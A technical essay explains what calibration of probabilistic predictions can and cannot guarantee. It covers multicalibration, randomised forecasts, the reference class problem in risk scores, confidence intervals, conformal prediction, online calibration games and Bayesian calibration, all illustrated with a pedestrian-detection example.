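Group calibration requires agreement at each predicted value within each of several named groups. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (Zhao, Ma and Ermon, 2020) motivates it with a bank that overestimates credit risk for one gender and underestimates it for another. The errors can cancel in the whole population, so only a check within each gender reveals them. But a model can meet the requirement despite its errors if the groups are unrelated to them. Suppose half of the images of each kind come from rainy days, and pedestrians are equally common in both halves. The model that confuses A and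 C is then calibrated on both rainy and dry days.

Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, extends the requirement to a very large collection of overlapping groups, such as every group that a small circuit can pick out from the input. An image taken at night, in the rain and near a school counts in each of those three groups and in their intersections. For each of 20 yes-or-no features, a group can require a yes, require a no or ignore the feature, which gives about 3.5 billion groups. Most of these would contain too few cases to check, so practical versions tolerate larger errors in small groups. Zhao and colleagues add that calibrating a model for every such group is computationally difficult and does not cover groups defined by features missing from the input.

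Adversarial group calibration is a stricter standard that requires calibration within every group of inputs above a certain size, however complicated the rule that defines the group. Individual calibration is stricter still and requires a correct forecast for every input. For a yes-or-no outcome, the model must output the true probability each time, as the ideal model does.

### Why no sample can confirm individual calibration

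Suppose a model gives every image of kind B a 0.3 probability of having the label "pedestrian", and no image occurs twice. In one possible world, each image really has a 30% chance of that label. In another, every image has a fixed label, and 30% of the images are labeled "pedestrian". The model is individually calibrated in the first world but wrong about every image in the second, where every true probability is 0 or 1. But a sample with one label per image looks the same in both worlds.

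Zhao and colleagues turn this reasoning into a theorem about forecasts of a number, such as a temperature. The theorem covers any test that uses a finite sample and any forecaster without randomness that passes it with some probability. If no input is likely enough to repeat, there is another population in which the forecaster is badly wrong for every input and still passes at least as often. They prove a similar result for adversarial group calibration. In the second road world, the images labelled "pedestrian" form a large group for which 0.3 is wrong. The model could still be multicalibrated there if no simple rule can pick those images out.

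An analyst could rule out the second world by assuming that similar images have similar probabilities. But according to the paper, such assumptions are usually hard to verify and help less as the number of input features grows.

### Randomised forecasts

Zhao and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by letting the forecaster use random numbers. Their forecasts are distributions over the possible values of a number. Individual calibration means that, for every input, the actual value falls below the forecast's median half of the time, below its 10% point a tenth of the time, and so on. If tomorrow's temperature will be 20°C, a fixed forecast with a median of 22°C is always too high. A randomised forecaster with the same input can output a median above 20°C on half of its runs and below 20°C on the rest, so the actual temperature falls below the median half of the time.

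An analyst can check this with a single outcome per input by running the forecaster repeatedly. On each run, the forecaster draws a random number r between 0 and 1 and outputs a distribution. The analyst then checks whether the share of that distribution below the actual value is close to r. Developers can train a network to reduce the difference between that share and r, with a second objective that rewards forecasts concentrated near the actual value.

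That second objective is essential because a useless forecaster can pass the check. Roughly, the one constructed in the paper's appendix picks a centre at random from a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1,000 degrees, then outputs an equally wide bell curve around that centre. On a day that reaches 20°C, the actual temperature falls below the forecast's median in 49% of runs. The result would be almost the same for any city on any day, even though the forecaster never uses its input.

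A randomised forecaster can therefore be individually calibrated without giving correct individual probabilities. The match with frequencies comes from randomness in the forecasts, which is unrelated to the chances of different temperatures. Someone who receives one forecast sees a single random draw, which may be far off. Averaging many draws doesn't help, because the average forecast is no longer individually calibrated. Without randomness, a forecaster would have to output the true distribution to be individually calibrated, and no finite sample can confirm that it does. The method doesn't cover yes-or-no outcomes, which the paper leaves to future work.

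Randomisation can help when people could exploit a forecaster's errors. In a simulation, a bank approved customers when it forecast at most a 25% chance that they were unqualified, and customers applied only if they expected to gain. With an ordinary forecaster, customers could exploit consistent errors in their favour. Randomised forecasters made fewer consistent errors and earned the bank more, but they earned less than the ordinary forecaster when customers applied at random.

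### The reference class problem

An image of kind C belongs to several sets in which pedestrians appear at different frequencies. They appear in 10% of images of kind C, 63.3% of images given the same prediction by the model that confuses A and C, and 50% of the pool. A reference class is the set whose frequency someone uses as the probability for an individual case, and the reference class problem is the question of which set to use. The problem goes back to the nineteenth-century logician John Venn and to Hans Reichenbach, who named it. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that it affects every major interpretation of probability, including those that don't define probabilities as frequencies.

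In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) applies the problem to the fairness of risk scores, such as those that estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Many philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have said that if a tool is calibrated within racial groups, equal scores "mean the same thing" for people of different races. On this view, a judge could treat people with equal scores alike. Hu calls this the Same Meaning picture and argues that calibration within groups cannot give equal scores the same meaning across groups.

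Hu's example has eight equally large groups, defined by race, age and sex. Everyone in them receives a score of 8, meaning a predicted probability of 80%. One member, Emily, is white, female and 20 years old. Averaging Hu's figures over the sets that include Emily gives the following frequencies.

| Set of people with a score of 8 | Share with the outcome |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 80% |
| White | 80% |
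| Aged 20 | 80% |
| Female | 67.5% |
| White and aged 20 | 80% |
| White and female | 65% |
| Aged 20 and female | 65% |
| White, aged 20 and female | 70% |

The tool is calibrated by race, by age and by the two combined, but not by sex. Emily's score seems to mean 80% if we go by the calibration for race, but 67.5% if we go by the figure for women. As the set of cases narrows, the figure falls from 80% to 67.5% and then to 65%, before rising to 70%, and a fourth feature could change it again.

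Someone must therefore decide which set is the right one for Emily before they can say what her score means. On the Same Meaning picture, race settles this for everybody, so learning Emily's sex should not change anyone's estimate of her risk. Hu finds that very unlikely. She also considers the reply that equal scores mean the same only on average. That reply still requires choosing which people to average over, which was the original question. A claim only about groups also offers little comfort to a person whose own score is misleading.

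### Testing Hu's argument

The road images support Hu's main point. The model that confuses A and C is calibrated on both rainy and dry days. It predicts 0.633 for both a rainy image of kind A and a dry image of kind C, but pedestrians appear in 90% of images like the first and 10% of images like the second. Calibration by weather therefore does not show whether equal predictions mean the same thing for these two images.

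One of Hu's weaker supporting claims is that only a perfect predictor could be calibrated within every group, because one can always form a group from the cases a predictor gets wrong. This is true if any set of cases counts as a group. But then even the by-kind model fails, because the 120 images of kind B that show a pedestrian form a group for which 0.3 is wrong. Nobody can identify that group without seeing the labels. If groups must be identifiable from the input alone, a model that outputs the true probabilities is calibrated within every group, though no finite sample could confirm this.

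Hu also argues that defenders of the Same Meaning picture face a dilemma. If they have no method for finding each person's right reference class, they can't know what the scores mean. If they have one, they could look up the frequency in that class and wouldn't need to be assured that the scores are calibrated. The second half of the dilemma works only if the class contains enough records to give a reliable frequency. If it contained only three people, a score that drew on evidence from other classes could still be useful. But three records are also too few to check whether the score is calibrated in that class, so this objection does little to defend the Same Meaning picture.

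Hu accepts that calibration might matter to fairness for other reasons, such as its use as a diagnostic. The 67.5% figure shows that a score of 8 overstates the risk for women as a group, and the tool's developers could investigate why.

### Probabilities as outputs of a method

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, denies that Emily has a single correct probability. He doesn't discuss Hu's paper, but his account answers the reference class problem that her argument depends on. In his view, every probability is the output of a prediction method. The method describes a situation by selected features (an "abstraction"), then uses a predictor to turn that description into a number. A weather service, for example, takes measurements and feeds them into a computer model.

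He applies this even to gambling odds. Every number on a roulette wheel has equal odds under a description that includes the wheel's symmetry but leaves out the ball's motion. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette outcomes better than those odds and used it successfully in casinos.

Angelina Jolie said that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%, a number that presumably came from statistics on women with a particular genetic mutation. Höltgen thinks it was right to call this her own risk, as long as one remembers that it depends on the method. Choosing a reference class doesn't fully determine the probability. Two insurers could put a person in the same class and still reach different probabilities of death because they use different mortality tables.

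He defines calibration for any chosen set of cases, even if their predictions differ. A method is calibrated on a set if its probabilities add up to the number of events that occur in that set. Different methods may be calibrated on different sets, and he concludes that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". He recommends choosing a method that promises calibration on the sets we care about, which depend on what is at stake in each decision.

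This works well for the road images. The by-kind model and the model that confuses A and C are both calibrated in the usual sense, but the first gives an image of kind C a probability of 0.1 and the second gives it 0.633. Only the by-kind model's probabilities add up to the right number of pedestrians for each kind separately and for every combination of kinds. That is a good reason to prefer it, and it doesn't require saying which number is the image's true probability. Similarly, a method that used all three of Hu's features would give Emily 70% and would be calibrated by race, age, sex and every combination of them.

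Höltgen's account is less satisfying when people care about different sets of cases. A court that handles thousands of cases may want correct totals by race, while Emily may want the court to compare her with people who resemble her in ways it never recorded. If the court detains everyone whose risk exceeds 75%, it will detain her under a method that puts her risk at 80% but not under one that puts it at 70%. Höltgen explains how to choose a method once the sets are known, but not who should choose the sets or how to justify the choice to the person affected. So Hu's question about fair treatment remains even if there are no true individual probabilities.

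He also accepts that his account offers less support for rare, grave decisions. He thinks it is too much to assume calibration over so few cases when choosing a treatment for breast cancer. He suggests judging the policy behind a decision instead of the single decision, and says that good past calibration gives some reason, perhaps a small one, to trust a single prediction.

Using more features to describe each case reduces the disagreement between reference classes but leaves fewer examples in each class. The road pool has 200 images of kind C, 20 of which show a pedestrian. Four more yes-or-no features would divide these into 16 classes averaging 12 or 13 images each, with just over one showing a pedestrian. Changing one label would then change the frequency of pedestrians in a class by about eight percentage points.

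## Calibration as a frequentist guarantee

With only 12 or 13 images in a class, the frequency of pedestrians depends heavily on which images are in the pool. Frequentist statistics treats that frequency as an estimate of a more stable quantity, the probability that an image of kind C shows a pedestrian. It defines this probability as the share of such images that would show one if the camera kept recording them forever. Foster and Hart (2022) interpret the probability in a weather forecast the same way in *Calibeating*.

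The frequentist reading also changes what it means for a statement of uncertainty to be right. Trivedi and Nord (2025) explain in *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification* that validity belongs to the method, not to any single result. It depends on how often the method would be right if people applied it repeatedly to fresh samples.

### Frequency, long-run frequency and error

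Pedestrians appear in 20 of the pool's 200 images of kind C, a frequency of 0.10. Suppose the long-run frequency, which nobody knows, is 0.12. The error of the estimate is then −0.02. Another pool of 200 would have a different frequency and error, but the long-run frequency would still be 0.12. Grefsrud and colleagues show that the errors average zero over all the pools one might have drawn. Their typical size, the standard error, is √(0.12 × 0.88/200), or about 0.023.

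People often confuse these quantities. A model that outputs 0.10 for kind C matches the frequency in the pool exactly but is 0.02 below the long-run frequency. The output also doesn't show how large its error might be. With 20,000 images of kind C instead of 200, the standard error would fall to 0.0023, and the frequency in the pool would be near 0.12.

### A confidence interval for one bin

A confidence interval shows how large the error is likely to be. In the earlier test on 200 new road images, the bin from 0.8 to 1 held 40 images with an average prediction of 0.95. Of these, 34, or 85%, showed a pedestrian. The standard exact method for counts gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.70 to 0.94 for the long-run frequency in that bin. The average prediction of 0.95 is just above this interval, which is some evidence of overconfidence.

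The bin from 0.6 to 0.8 had the same gap of 0.10, with an average prediction of 0.70 and a frequency of 0.60. But it held only 20 images, so its interval runs from 0.36 to 0.81 and easily includes 0.70. A reliability diagram without intervals would make the two gaps look equally serious.

The 95% describes the method. If analysts drew many test sets and calculated an interval from each, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the long-run frequency. The share that do is the method's coverage. Once an analyst has calculated the interval from 0.70 to 0.94, the long-run frequency is either inside it or not, and a frequentist does not give that a probability. (Bayesian intervals do allow such a statement, at the price of further assumptions.)

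Checking several bins weakens the evidence. With five 95% intervals, the chance that at least one misses its target can be as high as 25%. An analyst who wants all five to contain their targets with 95% probability can use a 99% interval for each. The interval for the top bin then reaches 0.96, so it now includes the prediction of 0.95.

Ordinary intervals are also valid only if the analyst fixed the number of cases in advance. Someone who keeps labelling images until the interval excludes the prediction will eventually conclude that even a perfectly calibrated model is miscalibrated. *Distribution-free binary classification* (Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2020) gives wider intervals that remain valid at every sample size simultaneously, so the analyst can stop at any point.

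### Approximate calibration

No amount of data can show that the gap in a bin is exactly zero. Narrowing the interval around a frequency of 0.7 to ±0.001 takes about 800,000 cases in that bin alone. Even then, a model that is wrong by 0.0001 would usually pass. A developer also cannot construct a perfectly calibrated model from a sample. Even the constant model would have to output the exact long-run frequency of pedestrians, which a sample can only estimate.

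Gupta and colleagues therefore work with approximate calibration. A model is (ε, α)-calibrated if, with probability at least 1 − α, its output is within ε of the long-run frequency among cases with that output. They ask when recalibration on a held-out pool can guarantee this for every possible population, assuming only that the cases are drawn independently from that population. Statisticians call such a guarantee distribution-free.

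It is possible if the recalibrated model has a finite number of outputs. The developer sorts inputs into B bins, chosen without looking at the labels used for the next step, and outputs the observed frequency in each. If bin b has N held-out cases with frequency p̂, then with probability at least 1 − α the long-run frequencies in all the bins are within

√(2p̂(1 − p̂)L/N) + 3L/N, where L = ln(3B/α),

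of the observed ones. With ten bins of 1,000 cases and α = 0.1, the margin is 0.071 for a frequency of 0.5 and 0.028 for a frequency of 0.01. The formula is conservative, and for a bin of 40 it is useless. But its margins shrink towards zero as the bins fill, whatever the population. The guarantee concerns only the average within each bin, so grouping loss can remain however narrow the margins are.

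### The obstacle for continuous outputs

*Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) shows that intervals around the true probability for each individual input cannot be both distribution-free and informative if inputs never repeat.

The reason is that a sample with one label per image cannot show whether the labels are fixed or random, which is also why no one can confirm individual calibration. If the labels are fixed, the true probability for each image is its label, 0 or 1, so a valid 90% interval must contain the label at least 90% of the time. Because the method cannot rule this out, its intervals must contain the label that often even if every image of kind B really has a 30% chance of showing a pedestrian. An interval from 0.28 to 0.32 would contain that true probability but never the label.

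Barber calculates the minimum average length of these intervals. If the true probability is the same for every input, a 90% interval has an average length of at least 0.5 when that probability is 0.1, 0.83 when it is 0.3, and 0.9 when it is 0.5. In the last case, a method can achieve this minimum without any data by outputting the whole range from 0 to 1 nine times out of ten and an empty set otherwise. These limits hold for any sample size, even though the intervals need to be right only on average over new inputs.

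Real inputs sometimes repeat. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) shows that, with a sample of n cases, informative intervals become possible when there are far fewer than n² distinct input values and impossible when there are far more. For 10,000 cases, n² is 100 million. Repeats matter because two cases with the same input and different labels show that the input does not determine the label. With far more than n² equally common values, a sample will probably contain no such pair.

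The same obstacle affects recalibration. Platt scaling and temperature scaling map different outputs to different outputs, so they don't change which cases share a prediction. If the original outputs vary continuously, hardly any two cases share one, and the frequency at each prediction is as hard to estimate as the probability at each input. Gupta and colleagues prove that no such method can be distribution-free calibrated, even with unlimited held-out data. For α = 0.1, the guaranteed margin ε must be at least 0.2 on some population. Rounding the outputs to two decimal places and estimating a frequency for each of the 101 values would avoid the problem, although it merges some cases that the model had separated.

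This result is about the worst case and doesn't make binning the better choice in practice. Platt scaling generally beat the binning methods in the benchmark by Berta and colleagues, presumably because real frequencies tend to change smoothly with the prediction. A developer who assumes smoothness can also calculate much narrower intervals, but they may be wrong if the frequencies don't change smoothly.

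### Split conformal prediction

Guarantees are easier to obtain for the label, which people can observe, than for the true probability, which they can't. Conformal prediction, which Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2005, outputs a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe a common version, split conformal prediction. With 99 held-out images and a target of 90%, the steps are:

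1. Give each held-out image a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave to its true label.
2. Sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest.
3. Multiply 0.9 by 99 + 1, rounding up if necessary, to get a rank of 90. The 90th smallest score is the threshold.
4. For a new image, calculate the score that each label would have if it were the true one, and output all the labels with scores no higher than the threshold.

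The by-kind model outputs 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 for kinds A, B and C. Suppose its scores are 0.1 for 54 of the held-out images, 0.3 for 27, 0.7 for 12 and 0.9 for 6. The 90th smallest score is 0.7, so the set includes every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.3. The set is "pedestrian" for kind A, both labels for kind B and "none" for kind C. If the frequencies in the pool hold for new images, the sets contain the right label for 90% of images of kinds A and C and for all images of kind B, or 94% of images overall.

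The guarantee depends on ranks. If the new image comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 scores. The set contains the true label exactly when that score is no higher than the threshold, which happens for ranks 1 to 90. Coverage is therefore 90%, or higher if scores are tied, as they are for the by-kind model. With fewer than nine held-out images, the required rank exceeds the number of scores, and the method must output every label.

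The argument holds even if the model is poor or uncalibrated. The memorizing model is wrong on 27.6% of new images, and on those it gives the true label a probability of 0. Well over a tenth of its scores are therefore 1, so the threshold is almost certainly 1, in which case every set contains both labels. Coverage is then 100%, but the sets give no information about which label is correct.

The 90% is an average over possible held-out pools as well as new images. With one particular pool, the long-run coverage may be somewhat higher or lower. If there are no ties, its standard deviation across pools is about 3 percentage points for pools of 99 and 0.3 points for pools of 9,999.

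The argument also assumes exchangeability, meaning that the held-out cases and the new one would be equally probable in any order. Independent draws from one population satisfy this. Held-out images from summer and new images from winter don't, because one could tell from the scores which images came last. The training data need not be exchangeable with these cases, so developers can apply the method to a model that someone else trained. If the conditions of use change, they can weight the held-out cases to resemble the new conditions, which requires knowing what changed, or adjust the threshold as errors occur, which requires labels for the new cases.

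### Good coverage on average

Suppose 80% of a car's images are taken in daytime and 20% at night, and the sets contain the right label for 95% of the daytime images but only 70% of the night-time ones. The overall coverage is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90, which matches the 90% guarantee. But the sets miss the right label for 30% of night-time images, three times the overall miss rate of 10%.

A developer who anticipates this can set a separate threshold for each group. With 20 held-out night-time images, the threshold would be the 19th smallest of their scores. This requires choosing the groups and having enough labelled cases in each. Without assumptions about the population, no method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual input and still produce informative sets. Hullman and colleagues note that some applied papers nevertheless describe conformal sets as "personalized" measures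 of uncertainty.

Their main objection is that it is unclear how people should use a set. They describe a doctor who assesses a photograph of a rash online. A conformal method might output pityriasis rosea (a harmless rash), Lyme disease and a rare skin cancer. The set may remind the doctor of the cancer, but it does not indicate which of the three is most likely, or whether the chance of cancer is 2% or 40%. The doctor can directly combine a calibrated probability with how harmful each error would be, whereas the best way to use a set is undefined until the doctor adopts a strategy for choosing within it. Hullman and colleagues cite one result that sets are ideal for people who want to make the worst outcome as good as possible, but many decisions call for a different aim.

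The road example supports the objection. If missing a pedestrian is twenty times as bad as braking needlessly, the car should brake whenever the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. It should therefore brake for kind C, where the probability is 10%, but the conformal set for kind C contains only "none". Raising the target to 95% would make the threshold 0.9 and put both labels in every set, including those for kind A. The developer chooses the target before knowing what each driver or doctor stands to lose, so no single target suits them all.

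### Calibration without knowledge

Everything so far assumes that cases come from a stable source. But forecasters can also face a sequence with no fixed long-run frequency, such as weather whose pattern keeps changing. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) models the worst case as a game. Each day the forecaster announces a probability of rain, and an opponent called Nature decides whether it rains.

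If the forecaster's method involves no randomness, an adversary who controls the weather can work out each forecast in advance, then make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep the day dry otherwise. The frequency of rain after any given forecast then differs from that forecast by at least 50 percentage points. But if the forecaster draws each forecast at random from a suitable probability distribution, and the adversary must choose the weather before seeing the draw, the forecaster can be almost perfectly calibrated in the long run, whatever weather the adversary chooses.

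*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives a later proof that starts with an easier game, in which Nature first reveals the odds it will use. The forecaster can then calculate the probability of rain each day and announce it, rounded to one of a fixed list of values. These forecasts are nearly calibrated over a long enough period. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, extends this result to the original game. Because the forecaster can do well in reply to any odds that Nature announces, a single random strategy does equally well without the announcement.

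*Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2022) describes how such a strategy can work. The forecaster arranges for new errors to offset old ones. Suppose it has rained on three more days than expected among those with a 40% forecast, and on three fewer among those with a 50% forecast. The forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 40% and 50% for tomorrow. If it rains, the forecast is equally likely to worsen the record at 40% or improve the record at 50%. If it stays dry, the forecast is equally likely to improve the record at 40% or worsen the record at 50%. Either way, the expected effects nearly cancel, so the errors become small relative to the number of days. Foster and Hart call this "backcasting" because it repairs the past record instead of predicting tomorrow's weather. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) reports that the calibration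 error of known random strategies shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T days, and that no strategy can do better in general.

A good calibration record is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster knows anything about the weather. Suppose it rains every second day. Someone who always forecasts 50% is calibrated without having noticed the pattern. A second forecaster, who says 75% on the wet days and 25% on the dry ones, has noticed it but is miscalibrated. The Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.25 for the first forecaster and 0.0625 for the second, and Foster and Hart recommend it over calibration as a test of expertise. They also show that the second forecaster's miscalibration is easy to repair. Replacing each forecast with the past frequency of rain on days with that forecast soon turns 75% into 100% and 25% into 0%.

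Calibration still fails as a test of knowledge when more checks are added. An examiner could require the forecasts to match the frequencies on even-numbered days, on days after rain, and on every other subsequence that a computer program can pick out. Foster and Vohra report that a random strategy can still pass in the long run. They also describe a broader theorem by Alvaro Sandroni. If a test ends after a fixed number of days, and a forecaster who announces the true probabilities is very likely to pass it, then someone who knows the test but nothing about the weather can pass it with the same high probability.

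The only reason this theorem does not apply to the Brier score is that the score has no pass mark. If rain is as unpredictable as a coin toss, even the best forecaster scores about 0.25 in the long run, so comparing scores shows which of two forecasters is better but not whether either is an expert. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) considers contracts instead of tests. The forecaster's payment depends on the outcome, and the aim is to find terms that an informed forecaster would accept and an uninformed one would refuse.

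Knowledgeable forecasters can exploit the weakness too. Jain and Perchet (2024), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, study an expert who wants to influence a decision-maker and must pass a calibration test to be believed. Honest forecasts pass, but so can some that withhold part of what the expert knows, and these may serve the expert better. For example, an expert who knows that it rains every second day could announce 50% every day and still pass the test.

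A trained classifier with fixed outputs cannot hedge as these forecasters do, because hedging requires learning each outcome before making the next forecast. However, it can be calibrated without hedging when the cases come from a stable population. The constant model's calibration shows only that someone estimated the overall frequency of pedestrians well.

Foster and Hart still think calibration is worth having, because it lets people use forecasts without knowing how the forecaster made them. A traveller in a new city can use a calibrated forecast with the same rule as at home, such as carrying an umbrella when the chance of rain is above 70%. They also describe a large online retailer whose old forecasting model was not calibrated, so the staff who placed orders had learned to buy more than it predicted. When the company replaced it with a neural network that was both more accurate and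 calibrated, the retailer lost money until the staff stopped correcting for errors that the new model did not make.

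## Calibration and Bayesian probability

In the top bin of the earlier test, where 34 of 40 images showed a pedestrian, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.70 to 0.94. A Bayesian can give a probability that the long-run frequency lies in such a range, because she treats probability as a measure of how plausible something is, given the data and her other knowledge. If she starts by treating all possible frequencies as equally plausible, she gives a 95% probability that the frequency is between about 0.71 and 0.93, and a less than 1% probability that it is as high as 0.95, the model's average prediction.

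For a Bayesian, a forecast need not be an estimate of a frequency. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid writes that a subjective forecast of rain is rarely an estimate of some objective probability for that day. He prefers to regard it as an estimate of the event itself, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Because the Bayesian definition of probability doesn't imply that probabilities will match frequencies, a Bayesian needs some other reason to expect them to.

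### A prior on one frequency

Suppose we want the probability that the next image of some kind shows a pedestrian. Let θ be the unknown long-run frequency with which such images show one. The prior distribution describes how plausible each value of θ is before we see any images. Bayes's theorem gives the posterior distribution by multiplying the prior plausibility of each value by the probability of the observed labels given that value, then rescaling the results to total one. The posterior predictive probability that the next image shows a pedestrian is the average of θ over the posterior.

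A Bayesian can use the frequency θ without adopting frequentism. Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone who regards an endless series of yes-or-no outcomes as exchangeable (equally probable in any order) must reason exactly as if there were an unknown frequency with a prior over it.

Statisticians often use a beta prior, whose density is proportional to θ^(α−1)(1 − θ)^(γ−1). Setting γ = α favours neither outcome. If s of N images show a pedestrian, the data multiply this density by θ^s(1 − θ)^(N−s), so the posterior is again a beta distribution with larger exponents, and its average is

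(s + α)/(N + 2α).

The prior has the same effect as α extra images with a pedestrian and α without one. With α = 1 the prior is flat, so all values of θ are equally plausible at first. After one image with a pedestrian, the density becomes 2θ, and the mean of θ is 2/3.

| Prior | No images | One image, with a pedestrian | 3,000 images, 2,700 with a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the pool (α → 0) | undefined | 1 | 0.900 |
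| Flat (α = 1) | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.900 |
| Stronger (α = 10) | 0.5 | 0.524 | 0.897 |

The choice of prior matters a great deal after one image and hardly at all after 3,000. The predictive probability does not indicate how wide the posterior is. With the flat prior, the posterior's standard deviation is 0.24 after one image and 0.005 after 3,000.

Small classes are common in practice. Dividing the 200 images of kind C by four more features left 12 or 13 in each class, and some of those classes would contain no pedestrian. Matching the pool gives these classes a probability of 0, so a car would never brake for such a scene, however bad a miss would be. With a flat prior, a class of 12 images with no pedestrian gets a probability of 1/14, or about 7%. This is above the 5% threshold for a driver who considers a miss twenty times as bad as needless braking.

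### The Haldane prior

Grefsrud and colleagues use this formula to argue that anyone who judges probabilities by raw frequencies has implicitly adopted a prior. Taking the observed frequency s/N as the correct probability for a group of cases is the same as using the posterior average with α = 0. The corresponding prior, the Haldane prior, puts all its weight on θ = 0 and θ = 1. This amounts to assuming that either every image of the kind shows a pedestrian or none does. A single image with a pedestrian then rules out θ = 0 and leaves complete certainty, with a posterior average of 1 and a variance of 0.

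Grefsrud and colleagues add that the estimate is unbiased only if α = 0, because the prediction averaged over all possible pools is (Nθ + α)/(N + 2α). If θ is 0.9 and there is one training image, the flat prior gives 2/3 nine times in ten and 1/3 otherwise, for an average of 0.63. They conclude that a bias towards 0.5 conflicts with exact calibration but is desirable where examples are scarce, because it prevents confident mistakes. They would therefore judge calibration only where examples are plentiful and the prior has little influence, and assess other predictions separately.

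The conflict depends on their strict definition, under which a calibrated classifier outputs the long-run frequency at every input. Under the usual definition, which groups cases by their predictions, the raw frequency can be miscalibrated. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of image with long-run frequencies spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the pool has one image of each. A classifier that matches the pool gives a probability of 1 to the 500 or so kinds whose image shows a pedestrian, but only two thirds of new images of those kinds show one. The flat prior pulls the estimate for these kinds towards 0.5, giving the correct probability of 2/3.

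The predictions are calibrated here because the flat prior happens to match how the frequencies vary. If every kind had a frequency of 0.1 and the pool held 12 images of each, the flat prior's predictions would average 0.16, which is too high. More generally, Draper (2006) argues in *Coherence and calibration* that whether diffuse priors, which spread plausibility widely, help calibration depends on how past observations relate to future ones.

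### Calibrated on average over the prior

The example of the 1,000 kinds is an instance of a general result. Imagine many worlds, each with a frequency θ drawn at random from a Bayesian's prior. In each world she sees a pool of images D and announces q(D), her posterior predictive probability that the next image shows a pedestrian (Y = 1). By definition, q(D) = P(Y = 1 | D), where the probability averages over all the worlds that could have produced D.

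Now collect all the cases in which she announces some number p. For every pool in this collection, the probability of a pedestrian is p, so the average over the collection is also p:

P(Y = 1 | q(D) = p) = E[P(Y = 1 | D) | q(D) = p] = p.

That is the definition of calibration. The proof holds even with a small pool or a prior that isn't flat, as long as the worlds vary according to her prior. But she may live in only one of those worlds. The table compares her predictions after two images, using a flat prior, with the outcomes across all worlds and in a single world where θ is 0.9.

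| Images with a pedestrian | Prediction | Share of pools, all worlds | Frequency in the next image, all worlds | Share of pools, θ = 0.9 | Frequency in the next image, θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1/3 | 0.25 | 1% | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1/3 | 0.50 | 18% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1/3 | 0.75 | 81% | 0.9 |

Across all the worlds, her predictions are exactly calibrated. In the world where θ is 0.9, all three are too low.

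Her intervals behave the same way. The middle 90% of her posterior runs from 0.37 to 0.98 after two images with a pedestrian, and from 0.14 to 0.86 after one image with a pedestrian and one without. Over all the worlds, her 90% intervals contain θ exactly 90% of the time. But if θ is 0.9, only the first interval contains it, so the coverage is 81%. If θ is 0.5, the coverage is 100%, and if θ is 0.99, it is zero.

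Programmers use the average result to test software. *Bayes is calibrated by construction*, part of the guide to Stan, a widely used program for Bayesian statistics, describes the method. The programmer draws a parameter from the prior, simulates data from it, and has the software draw values from the posterior given those data. Over many repetitions, the original parameter should be equally likely to take any rank among the posterior draws. Unevenly distributed ranks reveal an error in the computation. Passing the test is no evidence that the prior suits the real world.

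### Dawid's theorem

More data helps if the prior covers the truth. With a flat prior and a stable frequency of 0.9, the predictions approach 0.9 as the number of images grows. Dawid's theorem concerns a forecaster who learns as she goes, but the events she forecasts need not be stable, independent or even similar.

The theorem assumes that the forecaster is coherent, meaning that her probabilities obey the laws of probability. De Finetti justified this requirement with bets. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.6 and a dry day 0.6 should think it fair to pay 60 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it stays dry. She pays $1.20 for the two bets and receives $1 whatever the weather. The theorem also assumes that she has one probability distribution over everything she might ever observe, that she remembers everything, and that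 she learns each day's outcome before forecasting the next.

An examiner then picks days on which to test her. The examiner may use any rule, such as "days with a forecast near 30%" or "days after rain", as long as each choice depends only on what is known the day before. Dawid proves that if the rule picks infinitely many days, she must believe with probability 1 that the difference between her average forecast on those days and the share of them on which it rains shrinks to zero.

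The proof uses her errors, each defined as the outcome minus the forecast. Given what she knows the day before, each error has an expected value of zero by her own probabilities and a variance of at most 1/4. Dawid weights the error on the nth chosen day by 1/n and keeps a running total. The squares of these weights sum to at most π²/6, so the variance of the total never exceeds π²/24, or about 0.41. By a standard theorem about such totals, the total converges to a finite value with probability 1. A second standard result then implies that the unweighted average of the errors goes to zero.

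The theorem requires daily feedback. A forecaster with a flat prior who had to issue every forecast on the first day would say 50% for each day. She would not expect to be calibrated, because she considers every long-run frequency equally plausible. The theorem therefore does not cover a network with fixed parameters.

This form of calibration is more demanding than the usual one because the days can be chosen freely. Suppose that a rainy day follows a rainy day 80% of the time, and a dry day follows a dry day 80% of the time. A forecaster who assumes that days are independent, with one unknown frequency of rain, will end up forecasting close to 50%. It rains on half of all days, so a reliability diagram would show good calibration. But on days after rain, she still forecasts about 50%, and it rains 80% of the time. The theorem still holds, because she gave probability zero to such a pattern.

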